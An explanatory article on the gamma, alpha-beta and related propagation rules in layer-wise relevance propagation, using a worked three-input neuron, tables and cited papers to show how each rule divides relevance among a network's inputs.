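# Gamma and alpha-beta rules in layer-wise relevance propagation

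## How relevance is passed back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. If an image classifier labels a photograph "boat", LRP assigns every pixel a number, its relevance, which is that pixel's share of the score for "boat". Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in their 2015 paper *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP works backwards from the score to the pixels, one layer at a time, using a propagation rule at each layer to determine how much of a neuron's relevance goes to each of its inputs.

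The gamma and alpha-beta rules pass relevance back through a network by giving more weight to inputs that raised a neuron's output than to inputs that lowered it. Practitioners use them mostly in the early layers of image classifiers. The simpler basic rule treats both kinds of input alike, and the reason for using the other two is how the basic rule behaves at neurons where some inputs raise the output and others lower it.

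### The forward pass

A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight that training has fixed, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. In many image classifiers this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For a neuron k with inputs j,

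a_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k)

where a_j is the activation of input j, w_jk the weight from j to k, and b_k the bias. The product z_jk = a_j·w_jk is the contribution of j to k. ReLU activations are never negative, so above the first layer the sign of a contribution is simply the sign of the weight.

In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. One can picture these weights as a small grid, called a filter, that slides across the image and produces one weighted sum at each position. On a colour image, a filter three pixels wide and three high has nine weights for each of the three colour channels, or 27 in all. Its outputs form a map of where a pattern occurs in the image. A convolutional layer contains many filters. Classifiers stack convolutional layers and usually finish with a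 few fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer below. VGG-16, a standard test model in this literature, has 16 layers and 138 million weights, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. "Lower" or "early" layers are those near the pixels, and "upper" layers are those near the output.

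The top layer has one neuron for each class, and each neuron's raw score is called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. LRP normally explains the logit of a class, before the softmax mixes in the scores of the other classes.

### The backward pass and conservation

LRP first runs the image through the network and records every activation. It then sets the relevance of one output neuron, usually that of the predicted class, equal to its logit and passes this relevance back toward the input. To see what in the image supports another class, such as the correct one after a misclassification, a user can start from that class's neuron.

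Each neuron k then splits its relevance R_k into portions, one for each of its inputs. Bach and colleagues call these portions messages; R_{j←k} is the message from k down to j. Two equations govern the messages:

Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k

R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}

In the first equation, the messages leaving neuron k add up to the relevance of k. In the second, the relevance of a lower neuron j is the sum of the messages it receives from all the connected neurons above it. Summing the first equation over all k and the second over all j gives the same double sum, so the total relevance of one layer equals the total relevance of the next. This property is called conservation. Because it holds at each neuron, it also holds between any two neighbouring layers and from the output to the pixels. If the logit is 12, the relevances of all the pixels sum to 12. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for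 Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where Kirchhoff's law for the current at each node guarantees that the current entering the circuit equals the current leaving it.

Once relevance has reached the input, adding the values of a pixel's three colour channels gives one number per pixel, and a colour scale turns these numbers into a heatmap. Relevance is positive for evidence that supports the class and negative for evidence against it. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates urban scenes from all others, for which buildings and cars would receive positive relevance and trees negative. In their heatmap for an image classified as "rooster", the bird's head and comb have the most relevance.

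LRP takes little computation because it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed it on VGG-16 at about 204 explanations per second. Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's gradient over many versions of the image, produced 5.8 per second, and covering up patches of the image one by one produced 2.4.

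Conservation is a weak requirement, though, and many rules satisfy it. Bach and colleagues give a deliberately bad example for a linear classifier, which divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares sum to 1, but every input receives the sign of the final score, so for a positive prediction even the inputs that lowered the score appear as evidence in its favour. The obvious next requirement is that the sign of a share should reflect the sign of the contribution.

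### The basic rule

The basic rule, which the literature also calls LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_j z_jk) · R_k

The fraction in brackets is the share of neuron k's relevance that goes to input j. Its numerator is j's contribution to k, and its denominator is the sum of the contributions of all the inputs to k. The outer sum adds up the relevance that j receives from every neuron above it. An input gets a large share when it is strongly active and has a large weight. An inactive input gets nothing, however large its weight, so the heatmap depends on the image as well as the network.

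A single neuron with three inputs is enough to show how the rule behaves. Suppose the inputs have activations 3, 2 and 4, with weights +2, +2 and −2, and there is no bias. The contributions are +6, +4 and −8, and the neuron's output is 2. Let p be the sum of the positive contributions and n the sum of the negative ones, so here p = 10 and n = −8. The cancellation ratio, c = |n|/p, is the fraction of the positive input that the negative input cancels, which is 0.8 for this neuron.

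The basic rule divides each contribution by the neuron's output of 2, giving shares of 6/2 = 3, 4/2 = 2 and −8/2 = −4. These sum to 1, so the rule conserves relevance exactly. However, the first input receives three times the neuron's relevance, and the third receives four times the neuron's relevance with the opposite sign. The absolute values of the shares sum to 9.

(The rule from the previous section, which ignores signs, would give the same inputs shares of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. Nothing is inflated there, but the input that did most to suppress the neuron comes out as its strongest support.)

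When a neuron has a bias and the denominator includes it, the bias receives a share of the relevance. A positive bias absorbs relevance and a negative one adds some, so relevance is only approximately conserved. The epsilon rule, or LRP-ε, modifies the basic rule by adding a small constant ε, with the same sign as the denominator, to the denominator. This prevents division by zero and also absorbs a little relevance.

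Epsilon is a partial remedy because it shrinks all of a neuron's shares by the same factor. With ε = 0.5, the shares of the example neuron become 2.4, 1.6 and −3.2. They now sum to 0.8, so a fifth of the relevance is lost, and their absolute values sum to 7.2, still nine times the net. The shares shrink more in neurons with small outputs, which reduces the weight of those neurons in the heatmap relative to others, but the ratio of positive to negative shares within each neuron stays the same.

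### When contributions cancel

The figure of 9 depends only on the cancellation ratio, c = |n|/p. The absolute contributions sum to p + |n| and the output is p − |n|, so the absolute shares sum to (1 + c)/(1 − c). *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) gives a more general formula that reduces to this expression for the basic rule. The sum is 1 when nothing cancels, 3 at c = 0.5, 19 at c = 0.9 and 199 at c = 0.99. Conservation does not limit this sum, because it only requires the signed shares to sum to 1, as shares of +100 and −99 do.

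In a whole network, a small sum in the rule's denominator usually doesn't make the messages large, because the relevance arriving at the neuron is small too. Bach and colleagues list as a drawback of the rule that messages can take unbounded values when this sum is small, which is true of the fraction taken by itself. Samek, Montavon and colleagues write a neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k·g_k (the letter g replaces theirs), and the activation offsets the division. If g_k = 1 for the example neuron, it receives relevance 2 and sends down 6, 4 and −8, which are its contributions. If the negative contribution changes to −9.5, the output drops to 0.5 and the shares jump to 12, 8 and −19. But the neuron then has only 0.5 to distribute, so the messages are 6, 4 and −9.5.

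The neuron's output and its contribution to the score fell to a quarter of what they were, but the total absolute relevance it passes down rose from 18 to 19.5. The main difficulty is that a neuron that contributes almost nothing to the prediction can affect the heatmap as much as one that contributes a great deal.

Biases can also make the messages very large, depending on how the rule is written. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, 2025) states the basic rule with only the weighted inputs in the denominator, although the activation in its networks includes a bias. Suppose the contributions are +6, +4 and −9.9 and the bias is 2. The neuron's activation is 2.1 but the weighted inputs sum to 0.1, so the shares are 60, 40 and −99, and with g_k = 1 the messages are 126, 84 and about −208. Including the bias in the denominator reduces the messages to 6, 4 and −9.9,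 but they no longer conserve relevance exactly, because the bias absorbs 2 of the neuron's 2.1.

Nyiri and Gibaru attribute the poor heatmaps of the basic rule to these near-zero denominators, which amplify the values of surrounding pixels in both directions. They trained a small network of three fully connected layers on handwritten digits, enlarged to 50 by 50 pixels and set on an uneven grey background. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly. When they kept only the pixels that the basic rule ranked highest, from the top 1% to the top 50%, these pixels did not represent the digit well. On photographs with VGG-16, they call the result "quite disappointing". This is weak evidence by itself, because they judged a handful of images by eye and were arguing for a rule of their own. But it agrees with Samek, Arras and colleagues, who find the basic rule noisy in deep networks and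 would reserve it for simple functions such as the very top layers of a classifier.

The problem is worse in the lower layers because each layer redistributes the relevance it receives from the layer above, so the surplus of positive and negative relevance can grow at every step down. As in the small example, this surplus arises at neurons whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. The net output is then small, and the neuron passes large amounts of relevance of both signs toward the pixels.

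## The alpha-beta rule

The basic rule causes problems because it divides by a sum in which positive and negative contributions cancel. The alpha-beta rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed in the same 2015 paper, avoids this sum. It divides a neuron's positive contributions by their total and its negative contributions by theirs, then gives the two groups fixed weights, α and −β.

### The formula and conservation

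Let z⁺_jk be the contribution of input j to neuron k if that contribution is positive, and zero otherwise. Let z⁻_jk be the contribution if it is negative, and zero otherwise. Summed over all inputs, these give p_k and n_k. The rule is

R_j = Σ_k (α·z⁺_jk/p_k − β·z⁻_jk/n_k) · R_k

with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

z⁺_jk/p_k is the fraction of neuron k's positive input that comes from j, and z⁻_jk/n_k is the fraction of its negative input that comes from j. Both lie between 0 and 1, since a negative number divided by a negative number is positive. The minus sign in front of β gives an opposing input a negative share.

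Over all the inputs to k, the fractions z⁺_jk/p_k sum to 1, and so do the fractions z⁻_jk/n_k. The inputs' shares therefore add up to α − β, so the neuron passes on exactly the relevance it received when α − β = 1. Bach and colleagues presented this conservation as the rule's advantage over the epsilon rule.

The condition leaves one free parameter, because β determines α. Montavon and colleagues name each setting by its values, and most work uses either α1β0 (α = 1, β = 0) or α2β1 (α = 2, β = 1).

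Under the alpha-beta rule, the absolute shares of a neuron with inputs of both signs sum to α + β, whatever its cancellation ratio c. This sum is 1 for α1β0 and 3 for α2β1, while the basic rule's sum has no upper limit. The basic rule and α2β1 give identical shares at c = 0.5. α2β1 distributes less positive and negative relevance than the basic rule above that ratio, and more of both below it.

### The example neuron again

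The neuron from the previous section has contributions +6, +4 and −8, so p = 10 and n = −8. Under α1β0 the shares are 6/10, 4/10 and 0. Under α2β1 the positive shares double to 1.2 and 0.8, and the third input gets −1 because it makes the only negative contribution.

| Rule | Input 1 (+6) | Input 2 (+4) | Input 3 (−8) | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 | 9 |
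| α1β0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| α2β1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

The alpha-beta rule also removes the outsized effect that weak neurons have under the basic rule. When the third contribution changes from −8 to −9.5, the total absolute relevance that the neuron sends down falls from 6 to 1.5 under α2β1, and from 2 to 0.5 under α1β0.

The drawback is that the shares no longer depend on how strong the negative input was. If the third contribution is only −0.1, the basic rule gives shares of about 0.61, 0.40 and −0.01, which seems fair for an input that took 1% off the total. Under α2β1 the shares are still 1.2, 0.8 and −1, so an input with a negligible effect receives as much negative relevance as one that nearly switched the neuron off.

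### What a reader sees in the heatmap

With α1β0, no share is negative, so if the explained logit is positive, every neuron and pixel has relevance of zero or more and the heatmap has a single colour. Montavon and colleagues describe each pixel in this case as either relevant or irrelevant. The heatmap does not mark pixels that counted against the class. They may look like empty background, or they may carry positive relevance because they also supported the class through other neurons.

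An α2β1 heatmap shows positive and negative relevance together, usually in red and blue. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explains the score for "9" on an image of a handwritten 3. The gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, is blue because it is evidence against a 9. The gap at the lower left is red because a 9 has no stroke there either. An α1β0 heatmap for a positive score could not have coloured the upper gap blue.

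*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the same colours in heatmaps for classifiers of tissue images. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with red for pixels in favour of a class and blue for pixels that contradict it. The study used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

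Blue pixels take some care to interpret because negative relevance is propagated by the same formula as positive relevance, so its sign can change again in lower layers. If the example neuron has relevance −2, α2β1 sends −2.4 and −1.6 to the inputs that raised its activation and +2 to the input that lowered it. The last input gets positive relevance because it suppressed a neuron that counted against the class. A pixel's colour is the net result of many such paths.

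The rule also sets much of the balance between the colours. At every neuron with inputs of both signs, the negative messages total β/(1 + β) of the positive ones in magnitude, which is one half for α2β1. Bach and colleagues give this ratio as the reason their α2β1 heatmaps are "dominantly positive". They consider it reasonable for ReLU neurons, which fire only when their total input is positive, so the positive part must outweigh the negative (ignoring bias). That argument supports a ratio below 1, but not one half in particular. The amount of blue in an α2β1 heatmap is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence against the class the image contained.

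### Two sign conventions

The formula above has a minus sign before β, whereas the original, by Bach and colleagues, has a plus sign and requires α + β = 1, so their version of α2β1 has α = 2 and β = −1. Samek, Binder and colleagues use the same form, as do Nyiri and Gibaru a decade later. The minus form, with α − β = 1, appears in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) and in Montavon and colleagues' tutorial. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) omits α and writes the weights as 1 + β and −β.

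"β = −1" in one paper and "β = 1" in another can therefore mean the same rule. If someone puts α = 2 and β = 1 into the plus form, the inputs of the example neuron get shares of 1.2, 0.8 and +1. These sum to 3, so relevance triples at this neuron, and the input that suppressed the neuron appears to support it. Comparing the sum of the pixel relevances with the logit usually reveals the mistake.

The plus form also allows settings that the condition β ≥ 0 excludes. To illustrate conservation, Bach and colleagues use α = β = 1/2, which gives the example neuron shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. These sum to 1 without being inflated, but the suppressing input has the largest positive share, much as it did under the rule that ignored signs. For their photographs, Bach and colleagues chose a negative β.

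### Neurons with inputs of only one sign

The proof of conservation assumed that each set of fractions sums to 1. When a neuron has no negative input, every z⁻_jk is zero and so is n_k, which makes the β term 0/0. Montavon and colleagues suggest small stabilizing constants to prevent division by zero. With one in the denominator, the β term is 0 and does not offset the factor α. For example, if the only contributions are +6 and +4, α2β1 gives shares of 1.2 and 0.8, so the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received.

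Such neurons can be common. A filter with negative weights behaves this way wherever the inputs to those weights are inactive. An average-pooling layer, which replaces each small patch of activations by its mean, has only positive weights, so all its neurons behave this way when they follow ReLU activations. Doubling the relevance of a whole layer hardly affects the heatmap, because heatmap software commonly divides by the largest absolute value before colouring. Doubling it only at scattered neurons is worse, because the regions below them then look more important than their neighbours.

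The simplest correction is to use α = 1 and β = 0 at any neuron without negative input. This is the same as dividing the neuron's shares by their sum, which turns 1.2 and 0.8 back into 0.6 and 0.4. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) includes this division in its general account of LRP, where the fraction that an input receives from a neuron is its raw share divided by the sum of the neuron's raw shares. The corrected rule still jumps when a negative input appears. If a third input contributes −0.1, the shares switch from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to 1.2, 0.8 and −1, whereas under α1β0 they stay at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

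A neuron can also fire with only negative contributions from its inputs if its bias is large enough. For example, contributions of −1 and −2 with a bias of 5 give an output of 2. If the denominators leave out the bias, α1β0 has no positive contributions to assign relevance to, so the relevance disappears. α2β1 gives the inputs −1/3 and −2/3 of the neuron's relevance, which reverses its sign. Dividing by the sum doesn't help here, and Xiong and colleagues assume that the sum is positive.

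### Biases

In the original formula the bias belongs to the totals. Bach and colleagues add a positive bias to p_k and a negative one to n_k, so the bias takes a share alongside the inputs, and that share goes no further. If p and n include the bias in this way, the relevance that reaches the inputs is

1 − α·b⁺/p + β·b⁻/n

times the neuron's relevance, where b⁺ and b⁻ are the positive and the negative part of the bias. With a bias of +2 the example neuron has p = 12. Its shares under α1β0 are 0.5, 0.33 and 0, so the bias absorbs a sixth of the relevance. Under α2β1 they are 1, 0.67 and −1, and the bias absorbs a third. A bias of −1 has no effect on α1β0. Under α2β1 it takes over some of the negative relevance, the third share shrinks to −0.89, and the inputs together receive 1.11 times what the neuron had.

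Later versions mostly leave the bias out of the denominators, and Montavon and colleagues' sample code sets it to zero for the backward pass. Conservation is then exact for any neuron with inputs of both signs. Under the basic rule, the same omission could produce very large shares. The neuron with a bias of 2 in the previous section got shares of 60, 40 and −99 that way, but it gets 1.2, 0.8 and −1 under α2β1.

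The omission misrepresents the bias's contribution. That neuron owes nearly all of its output of 2.1 to the bias, but the rule credits the inputs. Montavon and colleagues advise keeping biases zero or negative from training onwards, which avoids the problem. A negative bias suits α1β0, which ignores everything that lowers a neuron's output, and it is also a condition of the Taylor argument for that rule.

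### Negative activations

After a ReLU layer, sorting contributions by their own sign gives the same result as sorting them by the sign of the weight. The results can differ when inputs are negative. Pixel values are often negative after preprocessing subtracts the average colour, and some activation functions, such as tanh, can produce negative outputs. For example, an input of −3 with a weight of −2 contributes +6, which raises the neuron's output even though the weight is negative.

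The alpha-beta rule can handle negative activations as long as it sorts inputs by contribution (activation times weight), as it does in Bach and colleagues' version and in the 2016 summary by Samek, Montavon and colleagues. Montavon and colleagues sort by weight in a formula they use for networks with positive activations, and that formula can fail badly when activations are negative. For example, if the inputs are 3 and −2.9 and both weights are +2, sorting by weight puts both inputs in the positive group. Their contributions nearly cancel, leaving a total of 6 − 5.8 = 0.2, so α1β0 gives them shares of 30 and −29. Sorting by contribution gives shares of 1 and 0.

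Neurons with negative outputs are harder to handle because the contributions that match the output's sign are then the negative ones. The generalized gamma rule covers this case.

### The z-plus rule and excitation backpropagation

When activations are non-negative, α1β0 simplifies to

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk) · R_k

where w⁺_jk is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. This is the z-plus rule, which is also the limit that the gamma rule approaches as γ grows. The negative weights have dropped out of the formula. They still matter to the explanation, because they helped to determine the activations and therefore how much relevance neuron k had to give.

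The simplification makes the rule easy to program. Montavon and colleagues compute it in four steps, which the example neuron can illustrate with its activations of 3, 2 and 4, weights of +2, +2 and −2, and relevance of 2:

1. Run the layer forward with only the positive weights and no bias. This gives p = 3·2 + 2·2 = 10.
2. Divide the neuron's relevance by the result: 2/10 = 0.2.
3. Run this number backward through the same positive weights, which gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.
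4. Multiply by the activations, which gives 1.2, 0.8 and 0.

The forward and backward steps are standard operations in any neural network library, so the method extends directly to convolutional layers. The α2β1 rule repeats the same four steps with the negative weights, which gives 0, 0 and 2. Subtracting this from twice the first result gives 2.4, 1.6 and −2.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) arrived at the same computation in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* while trying to locate objects in images using classifiers trained without location labels. They took their idea from a model of human visual attention in which neurons compete and the winners form the attention map. In their version the competition is random. Starting at an output neuron, the process picks the next winner from the inputs with non-negative weights, each with a probability proportional to its activation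 times its weight. It then picks from that winner's inputs in the same way, and so on down the network. The map shows how likely each position is to hold a winner.

The probability of picking input j from neuron k is j's share under the z-plus rule, which is 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for the example neuron's three inputs. Adding up a neuron's chances of being picked from every neuron above it is the same sum that LRP uses to collect messages, so if the relevance at the top is 1, a neuron's relevance equals its winning probability. Montavon and colleagues point out this equivalence, as do Samek, Montavon and colleagues. It depends on activations not being negative.

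The methods differ around this step. Zhang and colleagues usually stop at an intermediate convolutional layer and sum its channels instead of continuing to the pixels, where values can be negative. For activation functions with a negative lower limit, they shift the activations so that none is negative, instead of separating contributions by sign. If a neuron has no excitatory input, they set its probabilities to zero, so its signal ends there. They also add a contrastive version, which subtracts the map for "not this class", because the plain maps for different classes can look too similar.

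The random process can be used to interpret α1β0 but not α2β1, whose shares, such as 1.2 and −1, cannot be probabilities. Xiong and colleagues define a relevance measure that obeys the usual laws for adding and multiplying probabilities but may be negative. Most common LRP rules fit this measure because each neuron's shares sum, at least approximately, to 1.

### Why early work preferred α2β1

Bach and colleagues used α2β1 on a network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object, and other papers adopted the setting. Samek, Binder and colleagues kept it for consistency and noted that they had not optimized it. Papers began giving reasons for the setting in 2016, when Binder and colleagues stated that a fairly large β, such as 1, makes heatmaps sharper, and Samek, Montavon and colleagues wrote that α2β1 produces "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and can express contradicting evidence. Montavon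 and colleagues reported that a non-zero β makes explanations sparser.

A small example suggests why α2β1 makes inputs with mixed effects fade and those with consistent effects stand out. Suppose neurons A and B each have relevance 2. Input 1 supplies 60% of A's positive input and all of B's negative input. Input 2 supplies 60% of B's positive input and nothing else. Under α1β0, both inputs receive 1.2. Under α2β1, input 2 receives 2.4, while input 1 receives 2.4 from A and −2 from B, for a total of 0.4.

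These researchers valued sharpness in itself. Samek, Binder and colleagues argue that a heatmap should highlight the relevant parts and no more, and they used the size of the compressed image file as a secondary measure of quality. But a sparse heatmap can still misrepresent what the network used, and the claims about sharpness came mainly from looking at the heatmaps. These claims also varied. Binder and colleagues, whose pixel-replacement test favoured β = 1 over β = 0, describe the heatmaps from both settings as generally smooth.

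By 2017 the recommendation had changed. Montavon and colleagues reported that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow classifier, but that α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. They made α1β0 the default for hidden layers and kept α2β1 for cases where the heatmap is too diffuse or the user needs to see negative relevance.

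## The gamma rule and its limit

The alpha-beta rule avoids the basic rule's large shares by splitting the contributions into two groups, but this loses information about how strong the negative group was. The gamma rule keeps all the contributions in one sum, as the basic rule does, and gives the positive ones more weight. Samek, Arras and colleagues credit it to Montavon and co-workers in 2019, four years after the alpha-beta rule.

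### The formula

The gamma rule is the basic rule with altered weights:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk) / Σ_j a_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk)) · R_k

Here w⁺_jk is max(0, w_jk), and the user chooses γ ≥ 0. The rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative weights unchanged. The same altered weights appear in the numerator and the denominator, so the shares sum to 1 for any γ and the rule conserves relevance, apart from the effect of biases.

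If no activation is negative, boosting the positive weights is the same as boosting the positive contributions. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write the rule in terms of contributions, replacing each z_jk with z_jk + γ·z⁺_jk. The denominator for neuron k is then (1 + γ)·p_k − |n_k|. The two versions differ once activations can be negative, a case the generalized gamma rule handles.

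The example neuron has contributions +6, +4 and −8. With γ = 0.25, the positive ones grow to 7.5 and 5, the negative one stays at −8, and the sum rises from 2 to 4.5. Dividing each contribution by 4.5 gives shares of 1.67, 1.11 and −1.78.

| γ | Input 1 (+6) | Input 2 (+4) | Input 3 (−8) | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | 3 | 2 | −4 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.47 | −2.67 | 6.33 |
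| 0.25 | 1.67 | 1.11 | −1.78 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | −0.08 | 1.16 |
| Limit of large γ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The shares in every row sum to 1. Inputs 1 and 2 stay in the ratio 3 to 2 because γ multiplies both by the same factor. Only the balance between positive and negative contributions changes.

Dividing every altered contribution by 1 + γ doesn't change the shares, so the rule is equivalent to leaving positive contributions alone and dividing negative ones by 1 + γ. A negative contribution then counts for 80% of its size when γ = 0.25 and half when γ = 1. This reduces the cancellation ratio from c to c/(1 + γ), and the basic rule's expression for the absolute shares, (1 + c)/(1 − c), still applies with the reduced ratio in place of c. For the example neuron, γ = 0.25 reduces the ratio from 0.8 to 0.64, which gives 1.64/0.36 ≈ 4.56, the value in the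 table.

A modest γ therefore has a large effect on the most problematic neurons, those with c close to 1. At c = 0.99, setting γ = 0.25 lowers the ratio to 0.79 and the sum of the absolute shares from 199 to 8.6. A neuron without a bias can only fire if c is below 1, so its absolute shares sum to less than 1 + 2/γ. This bound is 21 for γ = 0.1, 9 for γ = 0.25 and 3 for γ = 1.

The ceiling also limits the influence of neurons that contribute almost nothing to the prediction. Under the gamma rule, the total absolute relevance a neuron sends down approaches zero as its output does. When the third contribution of the example neuron changes from −8 to −9.5, this total rises slightly under the basic rule, but with γ = 0.25 it falls from 9.1 to 3.7.

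### From the basic rule to the z-plus rule

At γ = 0 the extra term disappears and the formula is the basic rule. To find the other end of the range, divide the numerator and the denominator of a share by γ:

(z_jk/γ + z⁺_jk) / (Σ_j z_jk/γ + p_k)

As γ grows, the terms divided by γ vanish and the share tends to z⁺_jk/p_k, which is the z-plus rule, also called α1β0. Samek, Arras and colleagues mention the limit in passing, and Binder and colleagues list it as a known result.

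How fast a neuron approaches the limit depends on c. The negative shares sum in magnitude to c/(1 + γ − c), which is close to c/γ for large γ. For the example neuron, this sum is 0.08 at γ = 10 and 0.008 at γ = 100, so at a single neuron γ = 100 gives almost the same result as the limit.

A whole network can be further from the limit, and measurements by Binder and colleagues indirectly indicate how far. They took the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and made many copies of each with random noise added. They then averaged the heatmaps over each of two sets of copies and measured the distance between the two averages. For each LRP rule, they report the gradient's distance divided by the rule's distance. For sets of 25 copies, these ratios imply that on the convolutional network ResNet-50, the distance was about 2% larger under γ = 1,000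 than under α1β0, and about 6% larger under γ = 100. On EfficientNet-V2-S, also convolutional, it was 7% larger under γ = 1,000 and 60% larger under γ = 100.

On Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer (a network built around attention between image patches), the distance was about 11 times as large as under α1β0 even with γ = 1,000. This is probably because activations and neuron outputs in a transformer can be negative. The negative contributions to a neuron can then far outweigh the positive ones, and it takes a larger γ for the positive ones to dominate. Binder and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their figures also measure the stability of averaged heatmaps, and two rules could be similarly stable even where their heatmaps differ.

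### Gamma as an alpha-beta rule

Both rules give positive contributions one multiplier and negative contributions another, which suggests that one rule can be rewritten as the other. The conversion follows from the two definitions and is not taken from a paper. It assumes that the activations are non-negative and that the neuron has no bias and fires, so p is greater than |n|.

Take an input with a positive contribution z. Its share is α·z/p under the alpha-beta rule and (1 + γ)·z/((1 + γ)p − |n|) under the gamma rule. The two agree if

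α_k = (1 + γ)p / ((1 + γ)p − |n|) = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − c)

An input with a negative contribution has the share −β·|z|/|n| under the alpha-beta rule and −|z|/((1 + γ)p − |n|) under the gamma rule. These agree if

β_k = |n| / ((1 + γ)p − |n|) = c/(1 + γ − c)

Subtracting gives α_k − β_k = 1, the condition that the alpha-beta rule imposes. At each neuron, the gamma rule is therefore an alpha-beta rule whose α depends on how much that neuron's inputs cancel. For the example neuron, γ = 0.25 gives α = 2.78 and β = 1.78, and γ = 1 gives α = 1.67 and β = 0.67.

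The sum of a neuron's absolute shares should be α_k + β_k, which equals 1 + 2c/(1 − c + γ). *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* derives the same expression in a different way, for the neuron with the largest c in a layer.

The conversion also runs the other way. The α2β1 rule has β = 1 at every neuron, and setting β_k to 1 gives

γ = 2c − 1

For the example neuron, c = 0.8, so the equivalent γ is 0.6. The altered contributions are 9.6, 6.4 and −8, which sum to 8, so the shares are 1.2, 0.8 and −1, as under α2β1. At c = 0.5 the equivalent γ is zero, so α2β1 and the basic rule give the same shares.

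Below c = 0.5 the equivalent γ is negative, so α2β1 shrinks the positive contributions relative to the negative ones. This gives negative contributions more weight than they have under the basic rule, contrary to α2β1's reputation. The neuron whose third contribution was only −0.1 is an extreme case, with c = 0.01 and an equivalent γ of −0.98. There α2β1 in effect multiplies that contribution by 50 before dividing up the relevance, which is why its share is −1.

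For other settings of the alpha-beta rule, the equivalent γ is c·α/β − 1, which is positive only if c exceeds β/α. Only α1β0 favours positive contributions at every neuron, because its β is zero, which makes its equivalent γ infinite.

The table gives β, the total size of a neuron's negative shares, at four levels of cancellation.

| Cancellation ratio c | Basic rule | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 | α2β1 | γ equivalent to α2β1 |
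|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.17 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the gamma rule, a neuron passes on more negative relevance when its negative contributions are larger relative to its positive ones. If c is the ratio of negative to positive contributions, the ratio of negative to positive messages is c/(1 + γ). Under α2β1, that ratio is always one half. The amount of blue (negative relevance) in a gamma heatmap therefore rises and falls with the negative contributions inside the network, although the rule discounts them by a fixed factor.

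The gamma rule bounds relevance less tightly than α2β1 does. With γ = 0.25, a neuron whose positive and negative contributions largely cancel can send out up to nine times the absolute relevance it received, compared with at most three times under α2β1. The choice of γ is also somewhat arbitrary, because nothing in a trained network indicates that supporting evidence should get 25% more weight than opposing evidence.

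Neurons without negative inputs need a correction under α2β1 but not under the gamma rule, because with c = 0 the conversion gives α_k = 1 and β_k = 0 for any γ. If an input of −0.1 is then added to inputs of +6 and +4, the shares for γ = 0.25 change from 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to about 0.605, 0.403 and −0.008, with no jump.

### Computing the rule with modified weights

The z-plus rule took four steps with a copy of the layer that held only the positive weights. The gamma rule takes the same four steps with a different copy. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, gives Python code for them, which he last updated in 2019. For the example neuron, with activations of 3, 2 and 4, weights of +2, +2 and −2, relevance of 2 and γ = 0.25, the steps are:

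1. Replace every weight w by w + γ·max(0, w), which gives 2.5, 2.5 and −2, and run the layer forward on the recorded activations: 3·2.5 + 2·2.5 − 4·2 = 4.5.
2. Divide the neuron's relevance by the result: 2/4.5 = 0.444.
3. Run this number backward through the modified weights, which gives 1.11, 1.11 and −0.89. In a real layer, each input adds up what it receives from all the neurons above it.
4. Multiply by the activations, which gives 3.33, 2.22 and −3.56. These sum to 2, the relevance that the neuron had.

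The modified copy applies only to this layer. Its inputs are the activations from the original network's forward pass, and its output of 4.5 is used only in the division in step 2. Running the whole network forward with boosted weights would give an explanation of a different network.

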